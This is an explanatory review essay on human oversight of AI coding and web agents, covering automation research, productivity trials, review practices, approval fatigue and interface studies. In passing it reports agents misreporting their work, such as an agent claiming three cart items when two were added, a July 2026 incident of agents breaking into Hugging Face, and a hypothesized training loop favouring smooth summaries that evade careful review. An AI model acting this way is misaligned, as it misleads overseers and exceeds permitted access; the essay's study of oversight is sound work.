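**Unhelpful restructuring of the workflow.** Automation can add new tasks, disrupt the order of existing ones, and remove information people relied on. When paper mills moved operators into control rooms, the operators lost the smells and sounds that had helped them diagnose faults. Programmers reported a milder loss with Copilot, whose answers came without the discussion and competing answers found on a web forum.

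The new tasks are writing prompts and adapting the output. Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022), in *Grounded Copilot*, watched 20 programmers use Copilot in sessions of about an hour. Some wrote detailed code comments just for the tool, then spent time deleting them. In another study, designers of manufactured parts had to specify their parameters in advance, although they normally worked a design out step by step. Letting users correct a model's assumptions before it generates anything carries a similar risk. It gives them more control, but it also changes the order of their work by asking for decisions early.

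An interrupted person has to remember where she was, deal with the interruption, and then return to the task. Older experiments found that long and complex interruptions are the most disruptive, and that people cope better with interruptions between parts of a task than in the middle of a part.

Barke and colleagues found that programmers used Copilot in two ways. In *acceleration* mode, they knew what to write next and wanted to write it faster. In *exploration* mode, they were unsure how to proceed and used the tool to look at options. Short suggestions worked well in acceleration mode, but long ones broke programmers' concentration because they felt they had to read them. One experienced programmer already knew what to write but still stopped to check whether Copilot's suggestion was better.

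**Automation makes easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder.** Simple tasks are the easiest to automate, so people keep the hard ones and also have to supervise the machine. In aviation, the autopilot reduced pilots' workload in straight flight, when it was already low. During landing it could add to the workload, because pilots had to reprogram the system while starting landing procedures and talking to people on the ground. Likewise, in Barke and colleagues' study, Copilot helped programmers most after they had divided a problem into very small pieces. It didn't help them divide it, which was the demanding part.

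Simkute and colleagues also cite *Better Together?* (2022), an experiment in which 32 software engineers translated code from Java to Python, with and without AI-generated translations. People who saw several translations found the work more frustrating and mentally demanding. However, the same experiment is also evidence that AI can make a hard task easier. Only 11% to 67% of the components in the AI's translations worked correctly, yet participants got further in 30 minutes when they had them. Two engineers gave up early when working without AI because they didn't know the languages well enough, but both made significant progress with the faulty translations.

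The four mechanisms are plausible, but the review gives better evidence that these problems occur than of how often they do. A search for parallels with older findings will usually find some, and Simkute and colleagues don't count the cases in which an expected problem did not appear. They also rely heavily on a few studies. They use *Grounded Copilot* as evidence for all four problems, although 15 of its 20 participants were academics and its purpose was to develop a theory, not to measure productivity.

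### Five remedies, mostly borrowed

Simkute and colleagues also took their remedies from human factors. They didn't build or test a tool that uses them, and most of the supporting evidence comes from other kinds of machines:

| Remedy | What it could mean in a programming tool | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous feedback | Show which code and comments the tool relied on, mark uncertain passages, generate tests | Plant control and aviation, plus some work on AI code completion |
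| Personalization | Let programmers decide when suggestions appear and which code the tool can see | Operating rooms, plus a study of copywriters using AI |
| Ecological interface design | Show a rough plan and the finished code together, with the links between them | Aviation, medicine and driving |
| Task stabilization and timing | Give a brief alert before a long suggestion, and mark where the programmer stopped | Experiments on interruptions |
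| Clear task allocation | Give repetitive code to the tool and keep the overall design for the programmer | Aviation and control simulations |

*Ecological interface design* means building the screen around the structure of the work, so that people can see important relationships instead of reconstructing them in their heads. Information and controls should be in the same place, and each cue should correspond consistently to a real constraint of the job. In the bicycle recall, for example, the number of affected bikes determines the wording of the safety warning, the cost of the refunds and the list of shops to call. An ecological display would show these connections, so the press officer would see at once which sentences are wrong when the number changes. This approach seems promising for generative AI, but the studies that found benefits all come from the other fields in the table.

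The proposals for task stabilization and timing also rest on analogy with the older experiments, in which people who received a short warning before an interruption returned to their main task faster. Simkute and colleagues suggest that a tool should detect when a programmer is concentrating and offer only short completions until she pauses. Barke and colleagues had suggested something similar after watching their participants, but neither team tested the idea.

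Two of the remedies, feedback and personalization, have some direct support. For feedback, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested ways of highlighting uncertain parts of AI-written code in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*. For personalization, Simkute and colleagues cite a study by Chen and Chan in which copywriters produced worse advertisements when the AI wrote most of the text than when it only commented on theirs. They use this result to argue that users should be able to choose when help arrives, but it seems to be better evidence for the simpler claim that it matters whether the AI writes or reviews the text.

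That points to a more radical redesign, in which AI monitors people instead of the other way round. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM that also starts from Bainbridge, recommends considering when AI should take this role. Aviation specialists raised the same question about the autopilot. Spelling checkers already work this way, pointing out mistakes in what a person writes. The writer knows her own text and doesn't have to stay alert for someone else's errors. But she has to do the writing herself, which gives up much of the speed that made people want generative AI.

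Feedback and personalization, by contrast, look much like the uncertainty marks and settings that advocates of user control already recommend. The two views disagree mainly about how to divide the work. Bainbridge thought it was no longer enough to assign people and machines the tasks each does best, because that ignores how the two work together and how the person stays skilled and motivated. She also cited research which found that people need to know which tasks the computer is handling, and how. Otherwise they have the same trouble as a team whose members don't know who is responsible for what.

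Simkute and colleagues would let users assign tasks based on their own experience, including some that they trust the AI to do without oversight. This would reduce the burden of checking, but users would have to know in advance where the tool is reliable. Once they stop checking a type of task, they have no easy way to find out if they were wrong to trust the AI with it.

### Since the early Copilot studies

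Nearly all the programming studies in the review are about tools from 2022 and 2023, which completed a line or a function while the programmer typed. Developers now commonly hand a whole task to an agent. These studies are therefore mostly of historical interest as evidence for the claim that AI makes people less productive.

The best-known later test comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers completed 246 real tasks of about two hours each. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models.

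Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had reduced it by 20%.

Screen recordings show that the developers' work changed much as Simkute and colleagues described. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated. Still, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took only 9% of their time, so evaluation probably explains only part of the slowdown. Becker and colleagues suspected that the size of the projects, the unwritten knowledge they required, and the developers' expertise also contributed, since AI slowed developers down more on tasks they knew well. The trial was too small to separate these causes.

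The gap between belief and measurement matters for this whole literature because much of it relies on what users say about their tools. If experienced developers can be wrong even about whether AI saved them time, their complaints and enthusiasm are not good evidence of its effect on productivity.

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result from another setting. It estimates, from a randomized trial with 96 Google engineers in the summer of 2024, that AI features shortened a complex task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Those engineers all worked on a task set by the researchers, whereas METR's developers chose tasks from projects they knew very well, which left less for the AI to add.

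METR got a different result in a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and eventually covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect.

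METR considers even these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

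Figures from AI companies suggest a much larger effect. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, calculated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of an Anthropic researcher. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as valuable as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Still, this evidence is hard to reconcile with the view that AI makes programmers slower today.

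### What happened to review when output doubled

Bainbridge's argument was about what happens to the person's job, so greater speed doesn't refute it. The best recent evidence on that comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a single mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged into the product.

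The firm reached that point in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with other developers' output in the same months, and linked an increase by a factor of about 1.5 to AI use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how heavily to use AI.

The number of people reviewing didn't keep pace. The total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times over early 2025 and the pool of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The firm closed most of the gap with automated reviewers:

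| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total also grew to 3.1 times its earlier size, the number of these pull requests rose roughly ninefold. The number that received written comments from a person also grew, by about two thirds. People at this firm therefore did more reviewing than before, but it covered a smaller share of the code.

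He and colleagues found no sign that quality suddenly fell. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. When human reviewers looked at AI-written code, they left about 9% more comments than on other code, and it took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging.

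These measures are coarse, however, and miss undiscovered defects, service failures, and code that will be hard to maintain in three years. An approval without a comment is also hard to interpret. The reviewer may have read every line, or may have relied on the tests, as some of the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described doing. The firm was also unusually keen on AI and paid for unlimited use, so review may well change less or more slowly elsewhere.

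Public code shows a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that showed some trace of it. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor, so it may largely reflect a small number of very productive people. The review rate was lowest, at under 30%, for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators".

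### When worse checking still gives better results

None of this implies that automation makes the final product worse, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a coding tool makes 20 errors in every 100 tasks. Its users know this and check carefully, so they miss only 20% of the errors, and 4 get through. A newer tool makes 2 errors per 100 tasks. Its users have become used to good output and miss 70% of the errors, so an average of 1.4 get through. They have become much worse at checking, as Bainbridge would lead us to expect, but fewer errors get through than before. Even if they stopped checking entirely, only 2 errors would get through, compared with 4 for the older tool.

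The number of errors that remain in the finished work is the number the tool makes multiplied by the share that people miss. If users miss 70%, the newer tool gives better results as long as it makes fewer than about 5.7 errors per 100 tasks. If it makes 10, 7 would get through, which is worse than the original 4. The irony is therefore most harmful when a tool is good enough to make people relax but not good enough to be left alone. Some early programming assistants may have been in this range.

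The remaining errors may also be more harmful. In the example, the newer tool does more harm overall only if each error that gets through does almost three times as much harm as before (4 divided by 1.4 is about 2.9). That is quite possible. Simkute and colleagues cite a warning that AI can introduce subtle bugs that a human programmer wouldn't, and an agent that can make payments or delete files can do far more damage than a tool that completes lines of code.

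The amount of work matters as well. If the newer tool's users also produce 3.1 times as much, as the firm in He and colleagues' study did, then 4.3 errors get through in the time it took for 4 to get through before. Each piece of work is much more reliable, but the company has slightly more hidden errors in its product. The company may reasonably accept this because it also has three times as much product.

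He and his colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, decide in advance which changes can go through without a human reviewer, and keep track of the code that people no longer review. This applies Bainbridge's demand for a clear division of labor to a whole company. Reviewers could then focus their limited attention on changes to the payment system, for example, while a change to a button's color would go through without human review.

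## The case for protecting the people who oversee AI

Reserving human review for the riskiest changes helps only if the reviewer is still paying attention when one arrives. Mitchell and colleagues think we can't assume this, because supervising AI agents wears down the abilities it requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They don't think users can fix this by trying harder, so developers and employers have to support the overseer and should treat the limits of human attention as seriously as the agent's capabilities.

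### How supervising an agent wears people down

The argument starts from the user's double role. A press officer, for example, wants her agent to email a recall notice to journalists by noon, but she also has to stop the agent if something is wrong. Each time the agent asks for permission, she has to judge the step as an expert, remember the plan and think ahead to the consequences. Each request also delays the email.

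People who oversee agents also have too much to read. Agents show their users a *trace*, a record of their plans, actions and reasoning text, sometimes with screenshots. Mitchell and colleagues describe traces as dense, fast and spread across components that can change or disappear. Even a simple question, such as why the agent chose a particular tool, may be impossible to answer in practice.

Most steps turn out to be fine, so her attention falls. She starts to judge them quickly and by habit, and people don't easily switch to slow, careful thinking in the middle of a task. Eventually she approves whatever appears. This decline in attention among people repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions is called *approval fatigue*. Mitchell and colleagues expect her skill to fade over time as well, because she no longer does the work herself.

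The case for protecting overseers relies partly on the interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Most of the 17 developers interviewed never sought out an agent's reasoning while it worked, and some treated its plan as a reliable account of what it had done. When an agent fixed a mistake, developers felt they had to review everything again because it might have changed other parts of the code too.

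But the interviews also suggest a less worrying explanation. Many developers had already divided their work into small tasks, which made it reasonable to check only the result. They also adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of serious software, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Interviewing someone once can't show whether their attention has declined, and 12 of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Samir Passi co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent. The claims about the double role and the volume of material are therefore easier to accept than the claim that attention declines, which needs studies that follow the same people over time.

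### Careless approvals as training data

Mitchell and colleagues also worry that tired overseers could make the agents harder to oversee. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and a tired overseer might approve a vague but well-written plan that an alert one would reject. If the developer counts every approval as a success, training may favor confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These would make the next overseer less careful, which would reinforce the pattern. This could happen without anyone intending it if approval is not a reliable sign of good work.

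This feedback loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". One precondition is met, because user behavior already shapes some models. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the company behind the Cursor code editor trains its completion model on which suggestions users accept or reject. The company has since applied a similar method to its coding model, Composer. It releases new versions to users, observes how they respond and turns the responses into a reward for training, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. This doesn't mean that careless approvals have made these models harder to oversee.

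Whether the loop would start depends on the numbers. Suppose an agent can present a plan candidly, with its risks, or as a smooth summary without them. Alert overseers approve 90% of the candid plans and 70% of the summaries, while tired overseers approve 70% and 95%. If tired people make a share *t* of the decisions, the average approval rates are:

candid plan: 90 − 20*t*

smooth summary: 70 + 25*t*

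The summary does better only when *t* is above 20/45, or about 44%. Below that, the same training would reward candor. These figures are invented, and Mitchell and colleagues have no real data on how many approvals are careless or how strongly style affects them.

They also point out that developers increasingly replace human feedback with AI feedback, which makes human feedback a less dependable way to correct a model. But this also weakens the loop they describe, because tired people's approvals then have less influence on the model.

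### Six groups of remedies

Mitchell and colleagues collected remedies from earlier research and sorted them by what they do and which problem they address. Here is one mechanism from each of the six groups, applied to the press officer:

- *Strategic friction* makes the user think before accepting something. She writes down who should receive the recall notice before she sees the agent's list.
- *Decision design* saves her attention for decisions that need it. The agent finishes the whole mailing list and shows it to her as one batch, instead of asking about each address.
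- *Behavioral monitoring* measures how well she oversees. Her employer plants a wrong phone number in a draft to see whether she catches it.
- *Training and exercises* maintain her skills. She regularly writes a press release without AI.
- *Workload and scheduling* limits fatigue. After a long session of approvals, she has to take a break or hand over to a colleague.
- *Role design* covers who oversees and what they gain from it. Someone with no stake in getting the notice out by noon approves it.

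Separating the roles this way deals directly with the user's double role, but an agent meant to save one person's time now needs a second person. Mitchell and colleagues would also remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The software firm imposed such a target when it told its engineers to double their merged pull requests.

Mitchell and colleagues mark only two mechanisms as their own new proposals, both forms of behavioral monitoring. *Evidence-seeking signatures* track whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise. *Style-fatigue covariance analysis* checks whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user gets tired. This analysis could help detect the feedback loop, but the result would be hard to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that an agent might adapt to its user to prevent overload, and it could be doing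 so when it writes a shorter report for a tired reader.

They admit that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate performance. The measures may also stop working once people know about them. If the press officer learns that her employer times her reviews, she can leave the window open while she makes coffee. Planted errors are harder to game because she has to find them, but someone must catch the ones she misses before they reach the public.

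Breaks, rotation and separate roles are a sensible place to start because they don't require detailed records of how each person works, and they still help after an overseer's judgment has declined. The inventory lists at least one remedy for almost every combination of problem and type of mechanism, but it doesn't compare their effects or establish how well any of them work with agents.

### Oversight as a job

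Some overseers are alert and well rested but see no point in the work. Two studies examined this problem using SMART, a model from work psychology in which good work is stimulating, allows mastery and autonomy, connects people with others, and makes tolerable demands.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with 12 people from computer science and psychology who had experience grading student work. They were split into four groups, each of which met for two two-hour sessions. Participants had 20 minutes to check whether an AI had correctly graded two exercises with 41 answers each, which left them less than 15 seconds per answer.

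In all four groups, people started grading the tests again themselves. They later called this inefficient, and some had felt frustrated, bored or useless. On reflection, they preferred to check only some, such as unusual answers and those with zero or full points, where they expected the AI to do worse.

What participants looked for also affected how they felt. One concentrated on tests with full points, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another tried to stop AI errors from causing students to fail, and had a more positive experience than the rest of the group. However, an overseer who looks only for unfair fails will leave undeserved points in place, so oversight can become more satisfying without becoming more accurate.

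The participants wanted to understand their role, understand the AI, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with others. Faas and colleagues combined these four requirements with the SMART model to produce twelve design considerations, such as giving feedback on the effect of an intervention and separating the overseer's tasks from the AI's.

The groups also designed interfaces on paper. To avoid falling back into grading, two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests and kept only a button to finish the whole task. This choice challenges the design of agents that ask for approval at every step, but the workshops didn't test whether people catch more errors without the buttons.

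*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of a real oversight job. Eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week, saying how the assistant should have behaved. The study was action research, in which researchers examine a practical problem, change something and observe what happens. The team attended twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

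The tutors were fairly content with their freedom and workload. They mainly complained that the work was repetitive and gave them little connection to students, and that they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. One said the work was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students.

In week 9, the researchers let tutors choose conversations with a filter, save them for later, share interesting ones with each other, message students, and receive feedback on their own comments. They also revised the assistant's instructions once, using what the tutors had written. Tutors liked the filter and the sharing feature most. Ratings of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors, but they still weren't sure their work mattered.

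The tutors' ratings of connection to other people didn't improve in the same way. All but one rated it the same as before or lower, although several praised the sharing feature in discussion. Faas and colleagues suspect that the feature made tutors more aware of what was missing. This is possible, but the study was too small and short to settle it, with eight people using the new interface for about three weeks. The assistant also changed at the same time as the interface, and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear which change had which effect.

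The tutors didn't know what the assistant was supposed to do. One tutor noticed that they had criticized something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. An interface can show overseers where they disagree, but someone with authority over the assistant has to decide how it should behave. Until that person defines what counts as an error, nobody can say how many errors the overseers missed.

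### Will people adapt, or machines improve?

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues respond to is that people will get used to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for users to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorize actions in a plan already under way. They also cite reports from users who struggle to stay engaged, and argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

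Usage data give the objection some support. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The study found that new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and that people gave it more freedom as they gained experience. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, although The Decoder describes this increase as small.

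People seem to adapt by replacing routine approvals with occasional interruptions. This may be a better use of their attention, but it could also mean they have stopped checking most of the work. The reported figures don't show how many mistakes they caught. The difference between search engines and agents is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder this time. The user reports are weaker evidence because they include blog posts and an anonymous Reddit post.

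Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools, such as clearer explanations and more complete logs, will solve the problem. Several of their own remedies are tools. But they argue that a tired person won't read explanations carefully, and that explanations can be wrong or create unjustified trust. An interface also can't give someone time or expertise she lacks.

This is the most convincing of their replies, and the tutors' experience supports it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from fieldwork in a computational biology lab, pointing out that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. Employers therefore have to decide who may stop an agent, withdraw its access or make it redo the work, and must count this oversight as part of the job. Otherwise users become "moral crumple zones", people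 who take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. Better tools could still remove much of the burden, especially automatic checks that leave people less to read.

Finally, Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, will make human oversight unnecessary. They argue that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that safety frameworks and regulations already require oversight. They also argue that a flexible system serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them, and that training on users' preferences can't replace oversight when users prefer fluent and agreeable output.

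They are right about today's agents. One of their examples is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the AI model-sharing platform where two of the three authors work. The point about regulation is weaker, partly because the EU's oversight duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet and partly because a legal duty isn't evidence that oversight works.

Whether future agents will need human overseers is a harder question. Passi and Singh argue that better agents will fail less often but never stop failing, and that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent. One failure they describe from the lab is a plausible plot with its labels shifted by one frame. But even if agents will always fail sometimes, people may not be best placed to catch the failures. If failures become rare and people are bad at noticing them, automatic checks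 may be a better investment, at least where someone can specify in advance what a correct result looks like.

### Fixing human authority in advance

In *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) want to rely less on vigilance. They propose "non-delegable junctures", stages of a process that a person must carry out however capable the AI becomes. At these stages, people set the standards for the rest of the work.

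Their example is qualitative content analysis, a research method for sorting material such as interview transcripts into categories. They reserve three stages for people: choosing the concepts and background knowledge for the analysis, deciding on the categories, and discussing the finished categories with colleagues or the people studied. An AI agent may suggest categories, but a person accepts, changes or rejects them. A separate agent then applies the categories to the transcripts, but the software doesn't let it start until someone has documented the discussion.

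This design has two advantages over watching an agent work. The record shows which decisions people made, and it doesn't depend on the agent explaining its reasoning honestly. The design would also have helped the tutors, because someone would have had to decide what the assistant should do before the review began. For the bicycle recall, the company could require a safety engineer to write the warning before the agent drafts the text around it.

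Lehle and Kaesmayr acknowledge that they haven't tested the idea with practitioners. The idea also depends more on vigilance than they suggest. The software can require a researcher to approve each category, but it can't make her think about it. If she accepts an agent's fortieth suggested category without reading it, she has the same approval fatigue as the press officer. Writing the standard herself, as the safety engineer does with the warning, is much harder to do without thinking. She could still avoid the thinking by asking an AI to write it for her.

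## Can people find a system's mistakes by reviewing its work?

All three views depend on people noticing when something is wrong. An edit button helps only someone who knows what to edit, a clear division of labor still leaves people some work to check, and a well-rested overseer still has to recognize mistakes. The evidence on this is mostly discouraging. In studies, people asked whether finished answers are correct accept many wrong ones, even when checking is their only job. Better displays help somewhat, but they can also make people more confident in wrong answers.

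### Twelve people and a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 participants. All participants worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that several of the researchers had helped build.

Magentic-UI is an agent that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. It has many of the features that advocates of user control ask for. Users can edit the plan before the agent starts and take over the browser at any time, and they must approve actions that can't be reversed. One panel lists the plan, each action and a summary of each group of actions. Another shows the browser live and keeps screenshots, which users can open by clicking an icon next to an action. When the agent finishes, it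 gives an answer with a short account of how it got there.

In the first study, each participant gave the agent three tasks at once. It had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, save all the tuna appetizers on a cooking site to a file, and work out what a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The participants and the agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations wrong. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

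The mistakes were small and easy to overlook. In the failed pizza order, the log showed that the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Most of the faulty recipe lists were wrong because the agent never scrolled down to the appetizer section. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got to the right answer.

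These figures combine the agent's failures with users' failure to correct them, so they don't measure the share of errors people miss. Some participants also noticed a problem but didn't act on it. One saw that the agent wasn't on the official website, which "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway. Others read only the final answer, or looked further only if it seemed unlikely. That will catch an absurd total, but it can miss an estimated ticket price that looks just like a real one.

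Eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else, largely because it was slow. This is a sensible way to use an agent, but it makes the agent's work harder to check. Participants found the record long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing something as it happened.

### Three ways to shorten the record

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed three shorter displays, all with links to marked screenshots:

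- *Flowchart* shows the agent's main actions as boxes connected by arrows.
- *Citation* justifies the answer in a short text, and clicking an underlined phrase opens the evidence for it.
- *Specification* mostly ignores the order of events. It lists the requirements that a correct answer must meet, with a tick next to those the agent met, and the assumptions the agent made, such as that a museum member won't bring guests.

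Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each display to judge three finished tasks, two of which the agent had got wrong.

| Display | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

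The ranking is uncertain because the percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23, and each display came with different tasks. The tasks shown with the specification may have been easier.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that its steps seemed logical, "so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it can show that the agent visited the right page without showing that it misread the price there. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still fail, so a sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct answer.

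But people also had trouble when the display left out the process. They went back to the full record eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation display. Participants liked the specification best on average and the original Magentic-UI display least. Yet when eight of them ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, the original came first because of its detail.

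### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

The final design put the specification and the full record on one screen. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with a copy of the original. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web freely and had about five minutes per task.

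Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' *g*, a measure of how far apart two averages are compared with how much individual results vary. This makes it possible to compare effects measured in seconds with effects measured on a rating scale. The usual formula is

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *SD*

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the average results with the new and old interfaces, and *SD* is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the two sets of results combined. *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects the estimate because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

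When participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 3.64 on a seven-point scale with the old interface and 4.82 with the new one. Dividing the difference of 1.18 by the combined standard deviation of about 1.34 gives 0.88. Multiplying that by a *J* of 0.96 gives a *g* of 0.85, which is a large effect.

| Outcome | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
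|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time taken over all tasks | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

According to the published averages, participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small improvement in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old interface.

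The gain in speed is uncertain because its confidence interval includes zero, and it applies only to errors that people caught. The interval for the effect on participants' confidence barely excludes zero. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a fair improvement in accuracy from the new interface. Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life.

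Still, how the researchers filled in the checklist plausibly explains the rise in misplaced confidence. They marked it by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. A commercial product would have the same problem unless something other than the agent checked the requirements.

A checklist also can't show what the agent never looked for. On at least one task, every participant thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough. One said they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the newest models more often solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning, so reviewers have less to examine.

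### What experienced developers do

Professional programmers have far more practice at reviewing other people's work. The 17 developers interviewed in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* used agents heavily, most of them daily. Their oversight took four forms:

- *Control in advance.* They wrote standing instructions for the agent, or listed things it must never delete.
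- *Planning with the agent.* They drafted a plan together and divided it into small tasks. Some wrote the crucial piece of code themselves to show the agent what they wanted.
- *Monitoring.* They watched the agent work and could stop it.
- *Review afterwards.* They read the changes, ran tests and asked for corrections.

Developers rarely watched an agent closely, so they mostly noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an agent taking unusually long. Stepping in worked poorly. One developer found that an agent that had gone wrong didn't recover even when given better information, so it was easier to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. If this is common, a stop button is more useful than a way to steer an agent mid-task.

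The developers put much more work into planning and into reviewing the result. Reviewing was hard because they hadn't written the code. One wanted to change something as minor as a font size and spent quite a while working out how. They used four shortcuts to cope:

- *Trusting the plan.* They approved a plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- *Trusting the tests.* If the code passed its tests, they took it to be correct.
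- *Skimming.* They glanced over summaries and the names of functions, or asked the agent to draw a diagram of its changes.
- *Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory.* One developer released a feature written in Go, a language he or she hadn't known a month earlier. The developer had read every line, "and they looked legit."

Relying on tests is the best of these, because a test runs the code, and its result doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks. However, if the agent writes both the code and the tests, it may misunderstand the task the same way in both. One developer therefore wanted people to take full responsibility for the tests, and thought that nobody would then need to read the code. This would be an improvement, since a good set of tests defines what the code should do and is usually easier to judge than the code.

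Trusting the plan is riskier, for the same reason that trusting the flowchart was. Trusting the agent in areas people don't know well is probably worst, since they then rely on it most where they are least able to catch its mistakes. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the agents are right, but two agents trained on similar material can easily make the same mistake.

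The interview study treats these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair given how much code agents produce. But nobody counted the errors that got through, so we can't tell from the interviews which shortcuts are good enough. These developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, and the shortcuts may work less well for an agent that runs for hours.

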